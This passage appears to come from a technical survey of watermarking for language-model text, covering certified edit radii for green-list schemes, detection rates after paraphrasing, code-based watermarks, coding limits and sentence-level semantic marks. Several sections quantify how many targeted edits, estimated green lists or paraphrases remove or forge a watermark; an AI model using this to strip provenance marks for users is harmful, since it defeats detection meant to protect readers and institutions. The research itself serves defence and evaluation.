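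| Each split depends on | Scores changed per substitution | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed split) | 1 | 21 | 38 | 51 |
| One earlier token | 2 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Two earlier tokens | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Four earlier tokens | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Since a substitution is the most damaging edit in every row, its figure is also a valid radius for any mixture of edits.

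Other published bounds are more conservative about length. Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, gives a formula that assumes every edit causes both the largest possible loss of green units and the largest possible growth in length. No single token edit can do both, so the formula certifies only 13 edits in the fixed-split example. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) counts short windows of w tokens that match a pattern. It assumes that each insertion or replacement can lose up to w matches. Insertions are the worse case because they also add a window.

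The certificate covers a larger share of the tokens in longer texts. If 75% of the tokens are green and the split is fixed, it covers edits to 21 of 200 tokens (about 11%), 410 of 2,000 (21%) and 4,717 of 20,000 (24%). That share cannot exceed 25%, because replacing a quarter of the tokens can bring the green share down to one half. The average rewording of machine text described earlier changed about 35% of the tokens. Even if all 200 tokens in a short text were green, the certificate would cover 71 edits, about as many as an average paraphrase makes.

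### Unigram's robustness theorem

Zhao and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2023. If η edits turn a marked text y of n tokens into u, and η is less than n, their theorem gives

z(u) ≥ z(y) − max{(1 + γ/2)η/√n, (1 − γ/2)η/√(n − η)}.

The adversary may have unlimited computing power and any side information, including the green list. But the formula as printed is wrong. The proof uses (G − γn)/√n, which omits the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) from the denominator of z. When half the vocabulary is green, the omission understates the damage by a factor of two. In the worked example, the printed bound would certify 34 edits, although 22 substitutions are enough to remove the watermark. Restoring the factor gives 17 edits, which is safe but lower than the exact 21 because the theorem allows for a loss of 1.25 points per edit instead of 1.

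Zhao and colleagues show that watermarked texts usually score well before editing, under two assumptions about the language model. Its output must be varied enough on average, and making green tokens more likely now must not make them less likely later. They call the second condition "homophily". Without it, a model could follow every extra green token with an extra red one, which would cancel the evidence the detector counts. Under both assumptions, z grows in proportion to √n, so the number of edits the watermark can survive grows in proportion to n.

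A fixed split also makes false positives harder to control. All copies of a word have the same colour, so repeated words make the count vary more than it would under the z formula. Suppose six words appear ten times each in a 200-token text and the other 140 tokens appear once. The true standard deviation is then 1.9 times the nominal one, and a threshold of 4 would flag about 2% of such texts over random choices of the key, rather than the nominal 3 in 100,000.

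Zhao and colleagues prove a false positive bound that allows for repetition, but it is far too loose for short texts. Even for 200 tokens with no repeats, guaranteeing a 1% rate requires a threshold of about 45, while the highest possible score, for a text made entirely of green tokens, is 14.1. They used a threshold of 6 in their tests and found no false positives. That threshold reduces the number of certified edits in the example from 21 to seven.

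Another verifier counts each distinct token only once. This makes false positives easier to control, but the verifier misses more watermarked text. On LLaMA-13B text paraphrased by ChatGPT, its true positive rate at 1% false positives was 68%, compared with 78% for the ordinary count.

### One radius for each text

The green count varies between texts even when the model, key and settings stay the same. If each token is green with probability 0.75, independently of the others, most 200-token texts will have between 138 and 162 green tokens. With a fixed split, their certified radii range from 9 to 33. The provider can calculate a text's radius once the model has generated it, but can't guarantee the same radius for the next text.

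Predictable text is the main difficulty. Suppose the model gives one token a 99% chance of coming next. If that token is red, a bias of δ = 2 still leaves about a 96% chance that the next token is red. If it's green, the bias makes little difference because the token was already almost certain to come next. Averaged over random splits, the chance of green is about 52%, compared with 88% when many tokens are equally plausible. If half the positions in a 200-token text were of each kind, the text would average 140 green tokens, and its radius would be 11 instead of 21.

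A provider could increase δ at predictable positions, but *CORE-BREW* warns that forcing unlikely tokens can damage fluency and factual accuracy. Its scheme instead skips some of these positions, so it may need a longer text to collect the same amount of evidence.

Li measured radii on real output, using a watermark that colours bytes instead of tokens. Each colour depends on the previous byte, so one substitution can change two scores. Among 128 Qwen3-8B texts limited to 200 tokens, the verifier flagged only 40 before any editing, and the median radius was zero. With a limit of 400 tokens, the median was 6 bytes for Qwen3-8B, about the length of one English word, and 12 bytes for Gemma 4 E4B.

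### What a fixed split reveals

A fixed split is easier to learn because every output is evidence about the same lists. Zhao and colleagues estimated the lists from 0.7 million tokens of marked text and used them to choose synonyms. Detection AUROC fell from 1.000 to between 0.929 and 0.940 with lists estimated from two large samples of human text, and to 0.841 with the true lists. The edits also damaged the writing, raising perplexity from 45 to about 190.

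The certificate allows for an adversary who knows the lists, so the leak doesn't reduce the certified radius. In practice, though, evasion takes fewer edits, because the adversary no longer wastes any on red tokens. Forgery is the more serious problem, since soundness doesn't cover text written with knowledge of the green list. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the list from time to time. A split that depends on earlier tokens reveals less per output, but it at least halves the radius, as the table above shows.

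### Random edits and chosen edits

The worst case assumes that every edit hits a green token and turns every token it affects red. An editor without the key will do much less damage. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* calculates that scrambling a token's colour removes (2P − 1)/2 points on average, where P is the share of green tokens, or a quarter of a point in the worked example. With a fixed split, it takes about 87 random replacements to bring the average count down to the threshold, compared with 22 worst-case ones. The number of random replacements falls to about 50 if the split depends on one earlier token and about 21 if it depends on four.

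Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, compared random and targeted edits. They used the Gumbel-max watermark, in which the key assigns every candidate token a random number between 0 and 1 and the generator favours tokens with high numbers. On 400-token texts, the verifier's true positive rate before editing was 87.8% at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the true positive rate to 64.7%, while replacing the 5% that carried the strongest watermark signals reduced it to 30.2%.

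The usual score for this watermark has no upper limit, so no finite B exists and the general certificate doesn't apply. An individual text can still have its own certificate because scores are never negative, so an edit can't remove more than the affected tokens currently contribute.

Adding up token scores can also miss a faint signal that a better test would detect after random edits. In Li, Ruan and colleagues' model of a text with n tokens, the share of tokens that keep their signal shrinks like n^(−p), while the chance that the language model departs from its most likely token shrinks like n^(−q). They prove that reliable detection is possible when q + 2p < 1, but that sums work only when q + p < 1/2. With q = 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, the best test needs about 2.5% of the tokens to keep their signal, while a sum needs about 6.3%. Their test reaches the better limit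 by comparing the whole distribution of token scores with the distribution expected from human text. This guarantee covers edits that follow their model and does not provide a radius for a particular text.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) prove another average-case theorem in *GaussMark*. Their watermark adds a small amount of random noise to the model's weights, and the verifier tests whether a text fits that noise. The theorem concerns a variant they did not evaluate, which draws new noise for every token, tests each token separately, and counts how many pass. It covers random, independent substitutions of up to a fixed share of the tokens. If the test passes 50% of marked tokens and 10% of unmarked ones, and 20% of the tokens are replaced, their formula requires about 600 tokens to bring both error rates below 1%.

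For long texts, that can be a larger share than a worst-case certificate covers, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The token test must work equally well after every possible prefix, which is implausible where the next word is nearly certain. The proof also assumes that edits to earlier tokens don't affect the test on an unedited token, although the model's score for that token depends on the tokens before it. Block and colleagues expect the result to extend easily to random insertions and deletions. But the noise is tied to a token's position, so one insertion at the front would pair every later token with the wrong noise.

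Average-case models can also be too optimistic because they usually treat a replacement token as neutral, with the same chance of being green as any token in human text. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) shows that the chance can be lower. Suppose an editor replaces an unlikely token with one to which the model gave 80% probability. The generator would probably have chosen the likely token if it were green, so its absence from the original text suggests that it is red. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the chance that the replacement is green could be as low as 14%. A word picked at random from the whole vocabulary is close to neutral, but editors rarely choose words that way.

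Ye also identifies editors these models don't cover, such as a person who keeps the predictable words and rewrites the unusual ones, which removes the tokens that carry most of the evidence. Paraphrasing by a language model also broke the models' assumptions in Ye's tests, where paraphrased KGW texts retained less signal than those assumptions allow.

### When the verifier deletes tokens

In Hong and colleagues' signature filtering, the verifier first runs the ordinary watermark test. If it finds no watermark, it deletes a learned set of "signature" tokens that tend to obscure the watermark and tests again. On weak watermarks and predictable text such as code, this raised detection from 8–31% to 78–99%. The method's result about deleting on the order of √n tokens is about these deletions by the verifier, so it does not set a limit on watermark removal.

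Removing red tokens can cause a false positive because it raises the proportion of green tokens in any text. An unmarked 200-token text with 121 green tokens has a z-score of 2.97. If the filter removes 13 red tokens and nothing else, z rises above 4 and the verifier flags the text. For a text of 20,000 tokens with nearly the same z-score, 140 deletions are enough. That is only about eleven times as many deletions for a text a hundred times as long, because the number needed grows roughly with √n, where n is the number of tokens.

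An adversary must know the signature and control the colours of the tokens to exploit it. Such an adversary has already compromised the key and, as Hong and colleagues point out, could defeat the watermark without the filter. They prove a much more favourable result for an adversary who knows the signature but not the colours. The filter can then delete a number of tokens proportional to n while the added false positive risk stays below a chosen level. They also prove a √n limit for a filter whose deletions happen to fall on red tokens in ordinary text, which could occur if the verifier learned the signature from very similar documents.

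None of this weakens the counting certificate, because the filter runs only after the ordinary test fails to flag a text, so it can add flags but not remove them. With a fixed split, removing the mark from the worked example by deletion still takes 52 chosen deletions, far more than √200 (about 14).

### Detection rates after editing

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* also introduces UWBench, a benchmark that compares existing schemes on texts of about 500 tokens from three open models. It reports detection rates rather than certified radii. The table gives true positive rates at a nominal 1% false positive rate. SynthID is the watermark Google uses in Gemini, and EXP-Edit is a version of Gumbel-max that aligns the text with a list of keys.

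| Scheme | No edits | 10% replaced at random | 30% replaced at random | DIPPER paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, δ = 2 | 97.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 58.9% |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 62.1% | 1.4% |
| MCmark, best setting | 97.1% | 96.1% | 39.3% | 5.1% |
| SynthID | 97.3% | 26.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| EXP-Edit | 72.4% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 0.9% |

The first column may average over more datasets than the others do, which would explain why Unigram appears to improve after editing. At a nominal 0.1% false positive rate, Unigram caught 36.5% of the paraphrased texts and KGW caught none.

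In this benchmark, KGW's splits depended on the two preceding tokens, so one edit could change three scores. For a 500-token text that is 75% green, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, the certified radius is 32 edits with these splits and 98 with a fixed split. Replacing 10% of the tokens in a text of that length takes 50 edits, so the KGW certificate would not have covered that test, although the verifier still detected 92% of the texts.

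SynthID does well on unedited text but loses most of its detections after light editing. It gives each token 20 binary scores, which add up to 10 on average for an unmarked token. With the benchmark's two-token context, a single edit could lower the total score by up to 60 points.

Making a watermark more robust lowers text quality. In a summarisation test, Unigram and KGW at δ = 2 raised perplexity from 6.4 to about 8.3, while MCmark and SynthID left it almost unchanged.

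Unigram's lead after paraphrasing is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. The benchmark set its thresholds by formula, and repeated words can push Unigram's true false positive rate above the nominal one. At δ = 0.5, Unigram had a higher true positive rate than KGW at the nominal 1% level but a lower AUROC (0.803 against 0.863), as would happen if its threshold were too low. Zhao and colleagues set thresholds from measured false positives and found that, after the milder of two DIPPER settings, Unigram caught 73% of watermarked texts on one dataset at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 39% for KGW.

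## Watermarks built on error-correcting codes

A green-list watermark changes the model's writing, and anyone who collects enough output can start to estimate the lists. Watermarks built on pseudorandom codes are meant to be undetectable to any efficient program without the key, while still letting the verifier find the mark after editing.

Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom error-correcting codes in 2024. An error-correcting code is a set of strings, called codewords, chosen so that a decoder can recognise one even after some of its symbols have changed. The code is pseudorandom if its codewords look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

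### Steering a model with a codeword

Suppose first that the model writes bits instead of words, since sixteen bits are enough to number a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For each block of text, the generator uses the key to draw a new codeword of the same length. At each position, the model gives a probability p that the next bit is 1. The generator raises this probability by the smaller of p and 1 − p if the codeword has a 1 there, and lowers it by the same amount if the codeword has a 0.

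| Model's chance of a 1 | Chance if the codeword has a 1 | Chance if the codeword has a 0 | Bits that match the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the two shifts cancel out and the model still writes a 1 with probability p. But the text follows the codeword closely only where the model's next bit was uncertain. If p is 0.9 throughout, 40% of the bits differ from the codeword before an adversary edits the text. The decoder has to distinguish this from unrelated text, where 50% of the bits would differ.

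### What the theorems promise

Undetectability means that no efficient program can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even after many requests. This is stricter than requiring each response to have the right distribution. Golowich and Moitra (2025) show the difference with an extreme example in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*. If a model normally outputs a random string of bits, a generator could draw one random string as its key and return it every time. Each response on its own would have the right distribution, but all the responses would be identical. An undetectable scheme therefore needs fresh codewords, and the verifier can't just compare the text with a stored string.

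Soundness, as before, means that the verifier almost never flags a fixed text under a random key. Robustness to a stated set of changes holds only if the original text had enough entropy.

The empirical entropy of a text measures how unlikely the text was under the model that generated it. It equals the number of tokens times the text's base-2 log perplexity. A token with probability one half adds one bit, and a token with probability one adds nothing. If a model has only one possible answer, its output can't carry an undetectable watermark, because any other answer would reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

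All of these guarantees depend on a security parameter, λ. Raising λ makes the codewords longer and the failure probabilities smaller. The theorems apply only when λ is large enough, so they may give no guarantee for a 200-token essay.

### Hidden parity checks

Christ and Gunn's code uses secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions that contains an even number of 1s in a noise-free codeword. About half of the checks hold by chance in unrelated text, compared with slightly more than half in a damaged codeword.

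If each bit is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a check on t positions holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ / 2.

With 40% of the bits wrong, a check on three positions holds 50.4% of the time. If the checks are independent, the verifier would need about 250,000 of them for the excess over 50% to reach four standard deviations. With ten positions per check, it would need over 10¹⁵. The checks must therefore be short, with the number of positions per check, t, growing only logarithmically with the codeword length n.

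Short checks are also easier to find. An adversary can try every set of about log n positions, which takes roughly n^(log n) steps. That grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than most cryptographers want for security. Christ and colleagues mention an image watermark whose most robust setting uses checks on three positions in codewords of 16,384 bits, which leaves only about 730 billion possible checks to try.

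Undetectability rests on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. In LPN, a program receives many statements about whether the sum of some subset of a secret string's bits is odd or even, and a fixed share of the statements are wrong. The assumption is that no program can distinguish these statements from coin flips in a realistic amount of time. Christ and Gunn need either a strong version of this assumption or an ordinary version plus a second assumption about hidden parity checks.

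The code tolerates substitutions in any fixed share of its symbols below one half. The published watermark theorem covers random substitutions, but Golowich and Moitra note that a simple change to the proof extends it to a constant share of adversarial substitutions.

Deletions are harder to handle because parity checks refer to bits by position, so deleting the first bit means that every check uses the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn built a second code that survives random deletions, but its watermark guarantee assumes that the model's own errors are independent and equally likely at every position. Golowich and Moitra object that this assumption contradicts decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones.

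### Tokens that name positions

Golowich and Moitra's scheme, first presented in 2024, ignores the order of symbols within a block of text. A secret function converts the model's tokens into symbols, and each symbol stands for a position in an underlying binary codeword. If a block contains the symbols 7, 3 and 4, in any order, the verifier reads 1s at positions 3, 4 and 7 and 0s everywhere else.

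One insertion or deletion can now change at most one bit of the underlying codeword, and one substitution at most two. Reordering the text within a block changes no bits, so moving the last sentence of the bridge passage to the front would leave the codeword intact if the whole passage lay in one block.

The code also randomly assigns several symbols to each position. An adversary without the key can't tell which symbols share a position, so a new symbol is about as likely to correspond to a position that already holds a 1 as to one that doesn't. This lets the code survive edits to nearly all of its symbols. It needs that much tolerance because the model's own errors use up most of it.

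Golowich and Moitra's watermark tolerates edits to a constant share of the tokens, of order α², where α is proportional to the text's entropy as a share of the maximum possible. The edits can be any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The adversary may choose them after reading the text, but without the key and with limited computing power. The guarantee assumes that some functions look random on random inputs even though each depends on only about log n bits of its input. Golowich and Moitra consider this assumption weaker than Christ and Gunn's.

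The difficulty is the alphabet. If the code has A symbols, which must be at least the block length, the theorem requires a vocabulary of at least

(8A/α)^(2/α)

tokens. It also requires entropy of more than 6α times the maximum, so α must be below 1/6 even if the model picks every token completely at random. With A = 100, the vocabulary would need more than 10⁴⁴ tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest combining consecutive tokens into "mega-tokens", and groups of about ten would reach that size. But with fixed groups of ten, inserting a single word would shift the boundaries of every later group.

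### Scrambled polynomials

The 2025 construction by Christ and colleagues works with bits, which avoids the large alphabet. It starts from a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword lists a polynomial's values at n points. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at most at k points, so enough correct values identify the polynomial even when many other values are wrong.

The generator produces a codeword in three steps:

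1. It picks a random polynomial of low degree and computes its values.
2. It shuffles the positions and relabels the possible values at each position, both according to the key, and replaces a small share of the values at random.
3. It samples positions at random and writes each as a pair in binary, the position number followed by the value.

Each pair includes its own position number, so an edit damages only the pairs it touches. The verifier slides a window along the text and collects every pair within a few edits of the window's contents, which gives a list of candidate values for each position. It then undoes the scrambling and searches for low-degree polynomials that pass through enough of the candidates. If enough pairs survive, the original polynomial will be among the results. Unrelated text almost never produces such a polynomial.

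This code tolerates insertions and deletions totalling up to 1/400 of its bits, counting each substitution as two edits. The guarantee holds even if the adversary has the key and unlimited computing power. A provider could therefore publish the key and let anyone check for the mark without making it less robust. People with the key might also be able to forge the mark, and preventing forgery requires a separate defence.

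Undetectability depends on the permuted codes conjecture, which holds that no efficient program can distinguish the scrambled, noisy codewords from random strings. Christ and colleagues show that this follows from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers had used for private database searches. They also show that the permuted codes conjecture fails if the generator leaves out the shuffle, the relabelling or the noise. For small alphabets, they prove that a small number of codewords are close to random, but Reed–Solomon codes have large alphabets, so the proof doesn't cover them. The construction avoids the n^(log n) search that threatens the earlier codes because it has no short pattern to find. However, the conjecture is new, and few people have tried to break it.

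### What α⁷ means for a real text

Tolerating errors in 1/400 of the bits is not enough for a watermark, because the model's own errors can affect nearly half of them. Christ and colleagues therefore use a folded Reed–Solomon code, which attaches many polynomial values to each position number. They prove that the verifier tolerates edits to a share α⁷ of the bits, up to logarithmic factors, and that detection takes time λ^O(1/α⁴).

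Here α measures how much the model's output can vary. Formally, a stretch of ℓ bits must have empirical entropy of at least 8αℓ plus an amount that grows with λ but does not depend on ℓ. A bit can carry at most one bit of entropy on average, so α cannot exceed 1/8.

The exponent 7 comes from three effects. Entropy of order α raises the share of matching bits above one half by about α². A code with a margin of g above one half tolerates edits to a share of about g³, which is α⁶ when g is α². The adversary can also concentrate the edits on the stretches that contain the entropy, which reduces the tolerated share by another factor of α, to about α⁷.

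Even at the maximum, α = 1/8, the tolerated share of edited bits is about one in two million, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 16 bits per token, that is about one bit in 131,000 tokens. A 200-token text has only 3,200 bits, so the theorem doesn't protect it against even a single edit. For text with one bit of entropy per 16-bit token, α is at most 1/128, and the tolerated share falls to about one bit in 560 trillion. Halving α divides the tolerated share by 128 and multiplies the exponent of the detection time by 16.

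The codewords are also far too long. The published parameters attach s = 8/α⁴ polynomial values to each position number, which is 32,768 values at α = 1/8. Each value takes at least 15 bits, so one symbol of the codeword fills about 490,000 bits, or more than 30,000 tokens, and a codeword has many symbols. Undetectability also depends on the polynomial having a large degree, but the degree is n^(1/(s + 1)), which reaches 2 only when n has almost 10,000 digits.

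Christ and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and they list better exponents and faster detection as open problems. The theorem shows that a binary code can protect a fixed share of a text, however long the text gets, against an adversary who knows the key, but it gives no useful guarantee for a text as short as an essay or even a book.

### Public keys

With the scrambled polynomials, whoever embeds the watermark must hold a secret. With a public-key code, anyone can embed the watermark using a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can detect it. Several companies could then use the same watermark without being able to detect it in each other's text. Christ and Gunn's approach and Golowich and Moitra's both have public-key versions, but the first does not cover edits chosen by an adversary and the second needs the large alphabet. The scrambled polynomials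 don't adapt easily because the generator needs the shuffles, and publishing the shuffles would reveal the structure they are supposed to hide.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a code that survives substitutions, such as Christ and Gunn's, and converts edits into substitutions. The conversion is a random walk along the text that copies the current bit at each step and then either stays or moves on. With constant probability, it turns k edits into at most about k² mismatched positions, so 100 edits become at most about 10,000 mismatches.

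Because of the square, a single block of n bits survives only about √n edits. Huang and colleagues join many blocks, and the verifier needs to detect only one of them. A codeword of n bits in total then survives n^(1−c) edits, where the designer can choose any constant c above zero. The share of the text that can be edited is n^(−c), which shrinks as the text grows. With c = 0.25, and ignoring constants, the share is 10% for 10,000 bits and 1% for 100 million bits.

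The code is binary and relies on the same computational assumptions as Christ and Gunn's. But the adversary is much weaker than in the 2025 construction, because the pattern of edits cannot depend on the key or the codeword. Huang and colleagues do obtain a public-key code that survives a constant fraction of edits when the alphabet grows with λ. The paper's theorem for this code relies on Golowich and Moitra's assumption, but its comparison table lists Christ and Gunn's.

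These theorems are about codes, and the binary one does not directly give a watermark for ordinary text, because the model's own errors affect a fixed share of the bits and the guarantee covers only a share that shrinks towards zero. Huang and colleagues call a conversion with less distortion an important open problem, since it could lead to public-key codes with small alphabets that survive a constant share of edits.

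Huang and colleagues also increase capacity. The earlier edit-robust codes are mainly used to detect whether a mark is present, but their binary codes can also carry a message nearly half as long as the codeword.

### Text with little entropy

Writing each token as 16 bits leaves little entropy in each bit. It also makes the guarantees hard to interpret, because people edit words, not individual bits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses one bit per token instead. A secret function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and the generator tries to produce tokens whose bits match the codeword.

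At each position, the generator draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their bits differ, it outputs the one whose bit matches the codeword's; otherwise, it picks one at random. Because the codeword bit looks like a coin flip, this amounts to choosing at random between two ordinary samples, so the model's distribution does not change.

Suppose the model gave the chosen token a probability of at most one half, which means the token has at least one bit of empirical entropy. The two candidates are then different tokens at least half the time, and different tokens have different bits half the time. The generator can therefore steer in at least a quarter of cases. In the remaining cases, the output matches by luck half the time, so the overall chance of a match is at least

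1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

If a share δ of the tokens has this much entropy, about 1/2 + δ/8 of the bits match. With δ = 0.4, a 200-token text would have about 110 matches, compared with 100 by chance, a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations. Even a verifier that had the exact codeword, which the real one does not, would need about 1,600 tokens to reach four standard deviations.

The designer must also choose how often to change the secret function. Using a new function for every token would make the errors independent, but one deletion would pair every later token with the wrong function. Using one function for a whole block tolerates deletions, but the function can fail for the entire block. For example, if the model always chooses between the same two words, the function has an even chance of assigning both the same bit, which leaves the block with no watermark. Mazor and colleagues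 use one function per block and rely on some blocks succeeding.

Under the strong LPN assumption, the watermark survives substitution of any fixed share of tokens below one half, provided the positions are random. The adversary may decide in advance how to replace each word, for instance with a particular synonym, but may not choose which positions to change or take the context into account.

Proving robustness to random deletions again requires an extra condition. Mazor and colleagues either rely on a binary code that nobody has yet constructed or assume that the errors behave like independent coin flips, which they call unrealistic for natural language. They give the example of a prompt that makes the model put the same emoji after every word. The emojis carry no entropy, so errors are much more common at every second token.

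For edits chosen by an adversary, they use the scrambled-polynomial code. The tolerated share is then δ⁴, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent drops from 7 to 4 because the margin above one half is now proportional to δ instead of δ². But the text lengths remain impractical. If every token has exactly one bit of entropy, the margin is 1/8, and the 2025 parameters would need about 4,600 tokens for a single symbol of the codeword.

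| Construction | Adversary | Changes it survives | Alphabet | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Substitutes at random | Just under half of the bits | Binary | LPN |
| Christ and Gunn, second code | Substitutes and deletes at random | Just under half substituted, nearly all deleted | Binary | LPN and independent model errors |
| Golowich and Moitra | Sees the text but not the key | Edits to about α² of the tokens | Grows with λ | Random-looking functions of few bits |
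| Christ and colleagues | Holds the key | Edits to about α⁷ of the bits | Binary | Permuted codes |
| Huang and colleagues (code only) | Fixes the edits in advance | n^(1−c) edits | Binary | LPN |
| Mazor and colleagues | Substitutes at random | Just under half of the tokens | Any, hashed to bits | LPN |
| Mazor and colleagues, with the 2025 code | Chooses the edits | Edits to about δ⁴ of the tokens | Any, hashed to bits | Permuted codes |

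### The limit of 1 − 1/q

Better codes could improve many of these figures, but there is a ceiling that no code can pass. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that if a mark consists of symbols from an alphabet of size q, no sound verifier can reliably survive random corruption of more than a share

1 − 1/q

of them. For bits, the limit is one half.

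The proof uses an adversary who replaces every symbol with one drawn uniformly at random. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The resulting string is random and independent of the key. Soundness requires the verifier to almost never flag such a string, but robustness requires the verifier to almost always flag it because it came from marked text, so no verifier can satisfy both.

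The argument needs no computational assumption and applies to both secret-key and public-key schemes. Tolerating more false positives barely helps. A verifier allowed to flag a random string with probability c will miss a fraction of about 1 − c of the randomised texts, so a 1% false positive rate means missing about 99% of them. Francati and colleagues state the main theorem for fixed-length outputs and say it extends to variable lengths.

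The limit is also exact. The proof uses a scheme in which the key is itself the codeword, a random string, and the verifier flags any string close enough to it. For long strings, this scheme survives random corruption of any fixed share below 1 − 1/q. It would be useless as a watermark because the model would produce the same output every time, but it shows that no lower limit follows from soundness and robustness alone.

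For text, the limit of one half is less restrictive than it sounds. If 200 tokens are hashed to bits, replacing every token at random flips only about 100 bits, because about half of the new tokens hash to the same bit as the old ones. Replacing half of the tokens flips about 50. An adversary without the key therefore reaches the binary limit only by replacing the entire text. Applied directly to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a limit of 99.998%, which also means replacing essentially every token.

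An adversary who knows the hash function needs far fewer changes. In the low-entropy example with 110 matching bits, replacing ten well-chosen tokens brings the count down to 100. The limit is an upper bound on what any scheme can survive, and actual schemes can fail well below it.

Low entropy lowers the ceiling for whole tokens too. Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes only "Zero" or "One", each with probability one half. An adversary who changes at most half of the tokens can reach half of the sequences the model could have written. A verifier that flagged all of these would flag a random sequence with probability at least one half, which violates soundness. The ceiling is therefore that of a binary alphabet, even if the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, because the model chooses between only two of them.

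### Why marks tied to meaning remain possible

The adversary in Francati and colleagues' proof is allowed to turn the text into gibberish. Someone who wants to hand in an essay can't replace every word at random. The theorem doesn't establish whether a rewording that keeps the meaning would corrupt enough symbols, which depends on what the symbols represent.

Suppose a scheme computed one bit from the meaning of each sentence instead of from each token. Putting "Engineers inspected the bridge on Monday" into the passive changes five of its tokens but ideally leaves the sentence's bit alone. The limit of one half would still apply, but to the sentence bits, so a paraphrase could replace most of the words and stay far below the limit if it flipped only 10% of those bits. Making every sentence bit random would still remove the mark, whatever code the scheme used. Francati and colleagues suggest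 that a significant gain in robustness may have to come from the meaning or structure of the content.

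## Guarantees defined by meaning

Several watermarks now use the meaning of whole sentences, as represented by embeddings. They could certify paraphrases directly if somebody proved how far a faithful paraphrase can move an embedding. None of the schemes below has such a proof, and the available measurements suggest that ordinary paraphrases move embeddings much too far.

### Marking sentences instead of tokens

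SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, started this line of work. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe how it works. The key sets a few random hyperplanes through the origin of embedding space. Three hyperplanes divide the space into eight regions, and each sentence belongs to the region that contains its embedding. The generator then writes one sentence at a time:

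1. It uses the key and the previous sentence's region to choose the valid regions, in this case two of the eight.
2. It draws candidate sentences from the model until one lands in a valid region, at least a small margin away from the boundary.
3. If it reaches a limit on draws, it keeps the last candidate anyway.

The verifier splits a text into sentences, recomputes the valid regions and counts the sentences that fall in them. About a quarter should do so by chance, so the z-score for green tokens also works for sentences. A variant called k-SemStamp replaces the hyperplanes with clusters fitted to a collection of texts.

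Suppose a text has 12 scored sentences, all in valid regions. At the threshold that Diaa and colleagues set for a 5% false positive rate, detection requires seven valid sentences, so the text can lose five. But when one sentence changes region, both it and the next sentence can become invalid, because each sentence's region determines which regions are valid for the next. In the worst case, the watermark is therefore still detected after two sentences change region, but not after three.

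### How far a sentence can move

The certificate for one sentence is simple geometry:

> A marked sentence stays in its region as long as its embedding moves less than its distance to the nearest region boundary.

This guarantee holds against any adversary. It covers paraphrases only if every faithful paraphrase moves the embedding by less than that distance, and training an embedding model does not ensure that bound.

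SemStamp's margin in Diaa and colleagues' tests was 0.02, for embeddings of length 1. A cosine distance of d between two such embeddings corresponds to a movement of √(2d). Zha and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.064 after one round of paraphrasing, which is a movement of 0.36. They used different texts and a different embedding model, and SemStamp trains its own model on pairs of paraphrases to reduce this movement. But the training would have to reduce a movement of that size by a factor of about 18 to bring it down to the margin.

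The average case is much better, because most of a random movement runs parallel to the hyperplanes. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, give the chance that two embeddings at an angle θ share a region, over random choices of h hyperplanes, as

(1 − θ/π)^h.

A cosine distance of 0.064 is an angle of about 21 degrees, so with three hyperplanes the paraphrase would stay in the same region about 69% of the time. That helps explain why these watermarks often survive paraphrasing. But the formula assumes that nobody chose the sentences with the hyperplanes in mind, and it also needs a bound on the angle to guarantee anything about paraphrases.

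### PMark's moving boundaries

*PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets new boundaries for every sentence. The generator draws 64 candidates and scores each by its cosine similarity to a secret direction. It splits them at the median score and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on a random key bit. After doing this for four directions in turn, called channels, it picks one of the four remaining candidates at random. Averaged over keys, each sentence has the same distribution as in the unmarked model.

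A 12-sentence text carries 48 pieces of evidence, compared with 12 in SemStamp. To read them, the verifier must re-estimate the medians by sampling new candidates from the model at every sentence.

Huo and colleagues prove a bound for one sentence and one channel. If a rewording moves the sentence's embedding by a cosine distance of at most d, it cannot move a score across the median from more than √(2d) away. The probability that the rewording removes the evidence is therefore at most the share of the model's sentences whose scores lie within √(2d) of the median.

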